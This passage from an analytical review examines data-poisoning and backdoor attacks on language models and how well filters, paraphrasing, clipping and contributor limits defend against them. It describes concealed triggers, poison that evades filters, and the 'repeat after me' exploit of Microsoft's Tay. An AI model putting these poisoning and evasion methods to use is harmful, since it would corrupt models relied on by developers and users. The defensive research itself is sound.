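The association test from He and colleagues finds a trigger by counting how often it appears with the attacker's chosen label. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, showed that the trigger doesn't have to appear in the poisoned examples. They added 50 computer-generated examples to the training data of a film-review classifier. None contained any part of the phrase "James Bond: No Time to Die", yet the trained classifier labelled 49% of negative reviews containing the phrase as positive. Its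 accuracy on other reviews fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%. Counting the phrase therefore couldn't lead a defender to the poisoned examples.

Wallace and colleagues tested a perplexity filter by using GPT-2 to rank the training examples from most to least surprising. The poison examples often read badly, but a defender who read the top 622, about 9% of the dataset, would find only 18 of the 50. Reading the same number at random would find four or five, so the ranking was useful. The main difficulty was that many genuine reviews are also hard to predict, such as one with the phrase "appropriately cynical social commentary aside".

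Another ranking compared each training example with the reviews the classifier got wrong. The defender had to read 1,555 examples in this ranking to find 42 of the 50, and the method works only if the defender already knows the trigger phrase.

The method was weaker on a language model that generates text. After fine-tuning on about 50,000 Reddit comments and 150 concealed examples, the model wrote something negative about the Apple iPhone nearly 20% of the time.

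### Removing the examples with the highest loss

A model's loss on an example is high when the model gives the example's answer a low probability. (The loss averaged over the answer's tokens is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity.) If the poison contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data, removing the examples with the highest loss should remove much of the poison.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, planted 100 mislabelled examples among about 5,000 used to train a model with 3 billion parameters. The aim was to make the model treat negative text as positive if it mentioned James Bond. Without a defence, the attack worked 92.8% of the time. They trained a model on the data for two epochs (passes through the dataset) and ranked the examples by loss. The 6.3% with the highest loss, roughly 315 examples, contained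 half the poison. After they removed those examples and retrained the model, attack success fell to 35.2% and accuracy on clean text fell by 3%.

The result depended heavily on when the loss was measured. Before any fine-tuning, getting rid of half the poison required removing 22.4% of the data. After six epochs, the model had learned the poison too, so it required removing 53.2%, slightly worse than deleting examples at random. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has no obvious way to tell when to measure the loss.

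*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested the same filter on a different attack, which taught models to refuse requests about chosen topics or from chosen groups. In one experiment, poisoning 1% of the training data made a medical chatbot refuse 23% of questions from South Asian patients. Removing the half of the training data with the highest loss eliminated only 48% of the poison.

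Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the filter failed because chatbots have already learned to refuse harmful requests, so one more refusal doesn't produce a high loss. This is plausible, and if they're right, filters would struggle with the most dangerous poison, because it teaches behaviour the model already has. But their experiment can't establish this. They measured the loss after six epochs, when Wan and colleagues' filter also did no better than chance against the cruder attack it was tested on. Measuring after two epochs would have been a fairer test.

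### Tests on newer language models

More recent studies use poison that reads like normal training data. In *Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, the attacker works at an AI company and knows which filters it uses. The attacker wants to make a model favour either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom, through training that appears only to shorten its answers.

In two of the five datasets, the poison was in the answers, which looked like normal short replies and didn't openly mention the target. In the other three, it was in the prompts, and the attacker also controlled a second model that scored the answers during training. For one of these three, the attacker selected existing prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

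The word-frequency filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a clean reference dataset, then removes examples containing words with abnormal ratios. The researchers compared it with a filter based on similarity of meaning, a language model (GPT-5-mini) used to flag suspicious examples, and random removal of 10% of the data. The table shows the percentage of poison each method removed.

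| Method | Answers, turkeys | Answers, UK | Prompts, turkeys | Prompts, UK | Alpaca prompts, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Word frequency | 2 | 6 | 32 | 11 | 6 |
| Similarity of meaning | 16 | 7 | 68 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4 | 10 | 19 | 7 | 23 |

The word-frequency filter did best on the prompts about turkeys, probably because few ordinary prompts mention them. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of Alpaca's examples and the UK in 2.2%. In the three datasets with poisoned prompts, the filter removed at most 3% of the clean examples, but it never removed more than a third of the poison.

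Poison made up between 25% and 100% of each dataset in these tests, far more than an outsider could supply. When every example is poisoned, a filter that removes only the unusual ones can't help. It is also unclear how much the filters weakened the attacks that used prompts, because removing examples at random often weakened them by a similar amount.

The most worrying result for frequency filtering is that a developer who uses the wrong reference data could lose most of a useful dataset. Draganov and colleagues applied the filter to a clean dataset of harmful requests, of the kind used to teach models to refuse. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of clean examples, but the filter flagged 77.6%. The reference dataset contained everyday instructions, so the vocabulary of harmful requests looked abnormal. At a stricter setting, meant to wrongly flag 5%, the filter flagged 11.2%.

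An outsider with much less knowledge can also get past filters. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary contributor who knows only the subject of the training data, such as mathematics, and wants the finished model to reveal other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% in one model.

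Furukawa and Oprea then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tested four filters in ten configurations. Three of the filters were anomaly detectors and the fourth was a language model acting as a judge. They scored each configuration by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) with recall (the share of the poison that the filter flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

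The best configuration had an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. Its recall was 0.388, so it missed about 61% of the poison, and its precision was 0.369, so about 63% of what it flagged was harmless. Five of the ten configurations found no poison at all. The attacker hadn't designed the poison around any of these filters. It passed because it consisted of sensible mathematical questions and answers.

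None of the four filters counts words or documents, though, and counting might have worked better. The researchers removed duplicates before running the anomaly detectors. Judging by one detector's scores, this reduced the 100 poisoned requests to about five distinct ones, so each must have appeared about 20 times. If few genuine requests were repeated that often, counting requests before removing duplicates would have exposed the attack. A more careful attacker could presumably avoid the repetition, but it's unclear how well the attack would then work.

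### Why the data alone can't settle it

There is also a theoretical argument that better filters can't fully solve the problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that, without assumptions about the data, a planted feature is indistinguishable from one that occurs naturally.

Take the invented herb quillamint, which appears on 300 pages that all say it cures migraine. One possible explanation is that an attacker made up the herb and wrote the pages. Another is that quillamint is a real herb, known only as a migraine remedy, and that 300 people wrote about it. Suppose that the text is identical in both cases. A filter that sees only the text has to treat the pages in the same way. If it removes them with probability *q*, then

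$$\text{false acceptance} + \text{false rejection} = (1 - q) + q = 1$$

for these pages, which is no better than tossing a coin. More computing power or a cleverer way of counting wouldn't change this, because the two corpora have no differences to find.

Every filter therefore relies on an assumption about how poison differs from natural text. ONION depends on triggers making their sentences harder to predict, and the association test depends on triggers being more closely tied to a label than natural words are. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A filter fails when its assumption is wrong, as happened when Wang and colleagues' method flagged common slurs.

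Some poison may still be detectable. The argument applies fully only when natural data could have produced exactly the same text, and real attackers may not imitate natural data that closely. It also applies only to a defender with no outside information. A pharmacist would know that quillamint doesn't exist, and server records might show that one account posted all 300 pages. But outside information can also mislead, as it did when Draganov and colleagues compared harmful requests with a reference dataset of everyday instructions.

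### What a filter costs the attacker

Supporters of filtering can accept most of this and still want a filter, because many real attackers are crude. Wallace and colleagues cite the attacks on Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay as examples of unsophisticated poisoning outside the laboratory. Koh and colleagues found that none of the older attacks they tested could get past their five filters.

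Filters can also make a skilled attacker's poison less effective. When Wallace and colleagues kept the trigger phrase out of their 50 examples, attack success fell from 100% to 49%. Wan and colleagues tried a version of their attack in which every label was correct, so that a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. With 100 examples, success fell from 92.8% to 55.6%, and with 400 it reached only 77.6%. Having to plant several times as much poison also raises the risk that someone will notice it.

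It is harder to say how much extra work the filter makes for an attacker in practice. In one of Koh and colleagues' experiments, an older type of attack needed 286 minutes of computing to raise the spam classifier's error rate to 17%, while a new one needed 27 seconds. Once researchers publish a faster method, attackers can use it without repeating the research. Language models have also made fluent text easy to produce, so a filter that catches only badly written poison probably hinders an attacker less today than it did in 2020. If the attacker can also use a common trigger instead of a rare one, the filter loses another clue.

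### Rewriting instead of deleting

A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned could have a language model paraphrase all of them, keeping the meaning but changing the words. This could remove a nonsense word or an unusual phrase without anyone having to detect it, and it would keep the useful content that is lost when examples are deleted. Paraphrasing is affordable for a fine-tuning set with thousands of examples, but it would cost much more for billions of web pages.

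Rewriting is limited because a faithful paraphrase keeps the original's claims. If a page contains the claim that quillamint cures migraine, the paraphrase will too. A trigger that is a person's name or a topic would probably also survive, since replacing it would change the meaning.

Some attacks may not depend on exact wording. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer, although most of the experiments used datasets made up entirely of poisoned examples. Paraphrasing therefore looks most useful against triggers that depend on particular words, but these are often the easiest to find by counting.

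## The case for keeping rare text

Deleting a document, unlike paraphrasing it, loses its useful content. Opponents of rarity filters argue that this loss is worst for rare text. A developer who deletes one of a thousand articles on a subject still has the other 999, but the only article on a subject has no substitute. On this view, a rarity filter would harm the model even if it caught every poisoned document.

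### Learning from a single example

The theoretical argument comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which tries to explain why image and text classifiers memorise the labels of unusual training examples. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, include different species photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common, but many are so rare that the dataset contains only one example from each. A model often can't work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the label.

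Whether memorising helps depends on how common the subgroup is outside the dataset. If it makes up about one in *n* of all cases, more examples will turn up later, and memorising the first one improves accuracy on the others. If the subgroup is far rarer, memorising barely improves accuracy. But a single example doesn't show which kind of subgroup it came from, so a learner has to memorise examples of both kinds to get the useful ones.

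Feldman proves that the expected error is at least

$$\text{lowest possible error} + k \cdot \mathbb{E}[m]$$

where *m* is the number of examples that appear once in the dataset and that the trained model gets wrong, and *k* is the cost of each one, which depends on how common the subgroups are. Suppose that 50,000 subgroups follow Zipf's law and the dataset has 50,000 examples. Then *k* is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't memorise them adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate, when the lowest possible rate is about 15%.

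The theorem applies to any learning procedure, including one that filters the data first. If a filter deletes all the single examples, the model can only guess their labels, and it loses the full 7 points.

Some practical evidence supports this. Certain training methods protect privacy by limiting what a model can learn from any one example. In one comparison Feldman cites, a model trained this way read 82.7% of photographed house numbers correctly, while the same kind of model trained normally read 92.8%. These methods also add random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole gap. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorised rare examples can help a model combine features.

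The theory is about classifiers, though, and chatbots do much more than assign labels. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how well such theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets.

The argument also implies a risk in keeping rare text, because a learner that memorises every example will memorise mislabelled ones too, and presumably poisoned ones. Memorisation therefore makes rare poison effective as well as making rare text valuable. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that useful and mislabelled rare examples cannot be told apart by measuring only how strongly the model has memorised them.

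### How many documents a fact needs

For a language model, the closest equivalent to one of Feldman's subgroups may be a fact that few documents mention. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a quiz question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

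To check that the documents caused the difference in accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on facts that had originally appeared in many documents. It hardly changed on facts that had appeared in only a few, because the model rarely knew those answers even with the documents included. This result favours filtering, since deleting text that a model wouldn't have learned from does little harm. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

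Large models have since become much better at storing rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth.

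Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. Small models stored fewer facts to begin with. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

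A filter that deletes rare documents may therefore prevent a large model from learning facts that a 2022 model would never have learned from them. The evidence is indirect, because Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page visits. A little-read Wikipedia article may still have many copies elsewhere on the web, so some of the "rare" facts may not be rare in a training corpus.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked at more specialised knowledge. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. They checked the references and scored their accuracy from 0 to 1. The scores roughly followed

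$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation across 16 of the models. In a simpler straight-line version, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families.

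The curve shows no count below which text suddenly becomes worthless, so any fixed cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. However, the number of publications is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training data, which most developers don't disclose.

Rare text also matters when sources disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examined facts with competing accounts and used a web corpus to estimate how many documents carried each account. The more documents carried the less common account, the more often models gave both. A filter that removed much of the text carrying the less common account would probably leave the model with only the dominant one, whether or not it was right.

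### Whose text filters remove

Some groups of people would lose more than others if rare text were removed. Much of the evidence concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he running" can mean "he is running". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found it in at most 0.18% of the documents in each of the 12 pretraining corpora they searched.

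C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a block list. Deas and colleagues found 447,032 documents in African American Language in a version of the corpus made without the list and 280,604 in the standard version. The list had removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. An earlier audit by Dodge and colleagues in 2021 also found that the list removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters that use trained models to judge language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

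The 37% is a rough figure because the program that identified the documents made many mistakes. When speakers of African American Language checked a sample, they found its features in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The block list also partly served its purpose, since the speakers judged more of the text to be inappropriate or stereotyped in the version without it.

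Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied text about minorities rather than text by them. They ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined those that at least one filter flagged. Among these, a list of sexual words that C4's developers used flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, a small difference in the other direction.

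Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. But the annotators were two linguistics students who judged 500 sentences, and Stranisci and colleagues had picked many of those sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them.

These filters target particular words or styles rather than rarity, so the studies are only indirect evidence about rarity filters. The effect of a rarity filter would depend on what it measures. African American Language shares most of its words with other kinds of English, so a filter that counts single words might barely affect it, but one that scores whole sentences by perplexity could easily treat its grammar as noise.

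Text in small languages is at greater risk of being filtered out because nearly all its words are rare in a mostly English corpus, just as the Chinese articles were rare in Seo and colleagues' experiment. Technical writing is probably at some risk too, since many of its terms are rare.

A developer could limit the damage by counting separately within each language, so that the filter compares Welsh pages with other Welsh pages. But this would make poisoning easier in languages with little text. Three hundred poisoned pages would be negligible among a billion but a fifth of the text in a language with only 1,200 genuine pages. An attacker with that share could start to shift what the filter treats as normal, as happened in Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments with 30% poison.

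### What limiting extreme examples costs

A developer can keep unusual examples but cap their influence, a method called clipping, instead of deleting them. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) calculated how much clean information clipping loses and how much poison it lets through.

In the first case, training responds smoothly to poison, so a small poison rate *ε* shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*. A well-trained clean model sits at the bottom of its loss curve, where the curve is almost flat, so this shift raises the loss only in proportion to *ε*². Halving the poison rate therefore cuts the increase in loss to a quarter.

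Halder and colleagues trained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned conversations, in which a trigger led to gibberish or a reply in French. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of *ε*, but the exponent was a fraction instead of 2.

Their explanation is that natural data has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme examples are rare but carry a good deal of the information. If *X* is the size of an example's contribution, the chance that it exceeds a large value *u* is roughly

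$$P(X > u) \approx u^{-q}$$

The tail parameter *q* measures how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. About one example in 100 exceeds 10 when *q* is 2, and about one in 10,000 does when *q* is 4.

Suppose that the developer clips every contribution at a threshold *τ*. The clean information lost above the threshold is proportional to $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. The attacker can push each poisoned example up to the threshold, so the pull of the poison is proportional to *ετ*. With *A* and *B* as constants, the damage is roughly

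$$\left(A\,\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\,\varepsilon\,\tau\right)^2$$

A low threshold throws away too much clean information, and a high one gives the poison too much influence. The best compromise makes the two terms about the same size, which happens when *τ* is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$. Putting this back into the formula gives

$$\text{damage} \propto \varepsilon^{\,2-2/q}$$

When *q* is 2, the exponent is 1, so halving the poison cuts the damage by a factor of 2. When *q* is 4, the exponent is 1.5 and the factor is about 2.8, compared with 4 in the smooth case. The heavier the tail, the less a developer gains by removing part of the poison, even after adjusting the threshold.

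This calculation assumes many clean examples of every feature the model has to learn. If each feature has only a few, a single poisoned example can outweigh them, and the exponent becomes $q/(q+2)$. Halving the poison then cuts the damage by a factor of only 1.4 when *q* is 2 and 1.6 when *q* is 4. Rare knowledge seems closer to this second case, because there are few clean documents to contradict a poisoned one.

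Opponents of filtering can also cite the formula for the best threshold. In the ample-data case with *q* equal to 2, if the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, the best threshold rises by a factor of 10. A developer who expects very little poison should therefore do very little clipping. But the theory measures general loss of quality, so this advice could be dangerous if the threat is a backdoor.

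The theory's exact results are for a simplified form of linear regression in which each example involves only one feature. The theory is also about clipping, which keeps a weakened version of an extreme example, whereas a rarity filter deletes the example. An example can also be extreme without containing any rare words.

The link to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like a clipping threshold, because training ends before a model has finished learning some of the slower patterns. This gives some reason to expect a trade-off in language models, but a developer couldn't use the formula to choose a cut-off for a real corpus.

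### Developers already discard most of the web

Supporters of filtering can reply that developers already delete most of the text they collect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl. The table shows how much text each filter left.

| Filter | Text remaining |
|---|---|
| Requires at least two uses of common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
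| Keeps only English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules (these two filters and several others) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The first filter already counts words, but it removes pages that lack common words rather than pages that contain rare ones. After losses on this scale, a rarity rule that removed another 1% of the text would make little difference to the total. The quality of the text it removed, compared with what the existing filters remove, matters more.

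Some evidence suggests that frequency-based filtering removes lower-quality text. Seo and colleagues' models scored higher after a word-frequency filter had removed half of their training text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models did better when they trained several times on a small, high-quality set than when they trained once on a larger, less filtered one, and they were still improving after seven passes. But the German filters selected coherent, informative writing, so they could keep a good article on an obscure subject that a rarity filter would delete. General benchmarks may also fail to show that a model has lost obscure knowledge.

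Mohri and colleagues tested filtering in general by training models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Even documents with their words in random order helped the larger models, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

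If jumbled pages are useful, well-written pages on rare subjects probably are too. However, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their whole Common Crawl collection would beat training on the RefinedWeb version only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs. Until developers have that much computing power, they still have a reason to filter.

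Mohri and colleagues accept that false text could do harm if it looks like good text. They expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents gave it. But they found little text of this kind in Common Crawl. In medical genetics, for example, about twelve times as many documents supported the correct answer to an exam question as contradicted it. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but the experiments did not test an attacker who writes false documents on purpose.

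Supporters of filtering can also argue that a chatbot doesn't need to memorise rare facts if it can look them up. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model depended less on how often a fact had appeared in training when it was given relevant documents with the question. This could make up for some lost facts, but it would help less with small languages and dialects, because a model has to know a language fairly well before it can use a page written in it.

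## The case for limiting contributors, and chatbots that learn from users

Supporters of contributor limits argue that developers who keep rare text can protect against poison by tracking who supplied each text instead of how common its words are. Frequency is a poor guide to trustworthiness because a group of users can make almost any phrase common within a day, while a lone expert may write a page that resembles nothing else in the corpus. A developer who knows where each text came from can cap how much one account, website or supplier adds, or give less weight to text from those with a bad record. If a harmful text turns up later, the developer can also find everything else from the same source.

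Limiting contributors suits chatbots that learn from their users better than web text, because the company usually knows which account sent each message. Microsoft's Tay is the standard example of such a chatbot going wrong.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. Anyone could talk to it on Twitter or on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, and its developers wanted it to sound like an American aged 18 to 24. According to CNNMoney (2016), all its users talked to one central program, which picked up new language from them. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users.

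Microsoft expected some abuse. Peter Lee, a research executive at the company, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had "implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies and stress-tested Tay. Microsoft also said it had cleaned and filtered the public data it used to build Tay, but CNNMoney pointed out that this filtering didn't seem to cover what Tay learned afterwards.

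On launch day, users of the anonymous message board 4chan began encouraging one another to bombard Tay with racist and misogynistic messages. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that pieced together a timeline, puts the first 4chan thread at 11 a.m. For nearly six hours the users provoked Tay more or less at random, which in the blogger's view didn't poison it. At about 4.50 p.m. one of them found that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

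Tay was soon praising Hitler and attacking feminists. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and suspended the account within 16 hours of the launch, after Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. Lee apologised for "a critical oversight for this specific attack", which he blamed on a coordinated group. Fortune (2016) noted that he didn't explain what the oversight was.

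### Echoed or learned?

Tay is an example of data poisoning only if the abuse changed how it replied to other people. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces records from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classes the case as poisoning. It describes users skewing Tay's dataset through the "repeat after me" function, but a program can repeat a sentence on command without learning from it.

The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space first wrote that the repeated text had entered Tay's language system and come back in later replies, then withdrew the claim because they couldn't find any evidence for it. They found one offensive reply that nobody had dictated, a clumsy sentence linking the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler and atheism. They thought it looked like the normal output of a program recombining phrases from a large corpus. If so, it may have come more from Tay's original training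 text than from its users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, however, describes Tay as repeating users' words at first and then generating hostile conversations of its own.

Microsoft didn't publish a technical account of how Tay learned, so outsiders can't tell how much of its output came from each cause. The blogger had no access to the code. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay told the blogger that Tay was really a search engine. Tay also gave almost identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Some journalists suspected that staff were editing its tweets, but the blogger attributed the replies to a hand-written rule.

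A rarity filter wouldn't have helped in either case. If Tay was only echoing, the offensive text never needed to pass through training, so Microsoft needed a filter on what Tay posted. If Tay was learning, repetition would have helped the attackers. If 1,000 users had each made Tay repeat the same slogan once, it would have appeared in about 1% of Tay's tweets, far more often than most phrases. A rarity filter would have kept the slogan and been more likely to delete an honest user's unusual remark.

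A cap on each account wouldn't have stopped those 1,000 users either, because each of them sent the slogan only once. Tay is therefore weaker evidence for contributor limits than it might seem. Microsoft would have needed to notice that many accounts had started saying the same thing within a few hours, and then to tell an organised campaign apart from, for example, the reaction to a football result.

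Contributor limits work better when a few people cause most of the damage. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after its launch. The logs showed a single abusive user was responsible. The developer left the bot running to see if it would recover, and months later it still produced the occasional racist remark. Capping that user's influence early on would probably have prevented most of the racist output.

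### Filtering by message and by user

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether knowing who sent a message helps to find bad training data. The researchers worked at Meta AI, which had its own public chatbot, BlenderBot 3. They took messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled safe or unsafe, and assigned about ten to each of a set of imaginary users. In most tests, half of these users were honest and half were trolls. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of the messages and measured its error rate on clean ones.

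All the filters first divided the training messages into several parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part it hadn't seen. They repeated this until every message had a prediction. The message filter then deleted every message where the prediction disagreed with the user's label. The user filter deleted everything from any user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. A combined filter removed the worst users first and then checked the remaining messages one by one.

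The table gives the classifier's error rate in percent. The last column covers users whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. These users send only abuse that is hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and always mark it as safe.

| Filter | Honest users only | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 21 | 21 |
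| By message | 5 | 19 | 20 | 31 |
| By user | 6 | 23 | 20 | 38 |
| By user and message | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Filtering by user alone did worse against ordinary trolls than filtering by message. A fifth of each troll's labels were correct, and the classifier, which had only 200 messages to learn from, did worse without them. A company with millions of users could more easily do without that data. The combined filter did much better than either. It found 83% of the mislabelled messages, although 46% of what it removed had been labelled correctly.

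Another version kept every user but judged each message partly by the sender's record:

$$\text{trust}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the user's label for message *x*, *g* is the average of that probability over the user's other messages, and *α* sets how much the message itself counts. If *α* is 0.5, a doubtful message with an *f* of 0.6 scores 0.75 when the sender's other messages average 0.9. It scores only 0.4 when they average 0.2, and may then fall below the threshold. This version had an error rate of 15% against ordinary trolls and did no harm when all users were honest.

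No filter helped against gaslight trolls, and the user-based filters all made the classifier worse than using none. With the plain user filter, the error rate in this test rose from 21% to 38%, even though everything the filter removed was mislabelled. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the lack of correctly labelled examples of such abuse. This is a serious weakness, because a determined attacker is more likely to write subtle abuse than to reverse labels at random.

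Ju and colleagues also tried the trust score on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Crowdworkers had judged 31% of users' messages in this dataset to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. The score identified the bad messages more accurately than judging each message separately. This is useful evidence from real users, but the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the remaining messages, so the test doesn't show that filtering would have improved its replies.

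### Poisoned ratings

Users who can't write the training text themselves can still influence training through their ratings. A perplexity filter would catch little in the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, because the model had generated every reply itself and so had assigned each one a fairly high probability.

In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned ratings. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% afterwards. But when asked what the animal was, it gave its original answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The multiple-choice figures therefore overstate the effect that chatbot users would see.

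Teaching the model a bad habit through poisoning was easier than teaching it a new fact. After the standard amount of poisoning, the model left out a routine security check in 60% of the programs it wrote for open-ended requests. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write the code both ways, and training only had to change which way it tended to write it.

They also found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In multiple-choice tests on false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack. This rose to 81% with 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000 examples. It was still 73% with 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, though the poison rate was only about a tenth as high. This supports contributor limits, because honest users' ratings did little to dilute the poison, whereas a cap directly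 reduces the number of poisoned ratings. If each account could contribute only five ratings per training round, the attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100. Hillel and colleagues didn't test a cap, and it is unclear how well their result extends to commercial chatbots, which are much larger than their 7-billion-parameter model and learn from far more ratings.

### Which assistants train on their users

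In 2026, four of the largest AI companies reserve the right to train on some of what people type or rate:

- Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out still gives a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.
- Anthropic trains on conversations with the consumer versions of Claude if the user allows it, a policy it introduced in autumn 2025. It may also train on ratings and the conversations attached to them, as it explains in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*
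- Google uses Gemini conversations when a setting called Keep Activity is on. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, it also uses feedback, along with up to 24 hours of related chats, when the setting is off.
- Meta may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features, as it clarified in March 2026 in an update to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

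OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, though Anthropic may use conversations that those customers report as feedback.

According to Hillel and colleagues, companies collect feedback and update these assistants periodically, so unlike with Tay, they have time to inspect the data first. Letting users opt out of having their data used for training does not stop an attacker, who wants the company to use it.

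Privacy rules can make contributor limits harder to apply. Anthropic removes the user ID from feedback before using it, and doesn't combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. Google also disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. These steps protect users, but a company can't calculate a trust score like Ju and colleagues' without knowing which messages came from the same person. A company could still limit each person's contributions by applying the cap before it removes the IDs, or by replacing each ID with a random number that stays the same throughout the dataset. Neither method would reveal users' identities to the people who train the model.

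### Splitting the data and voting

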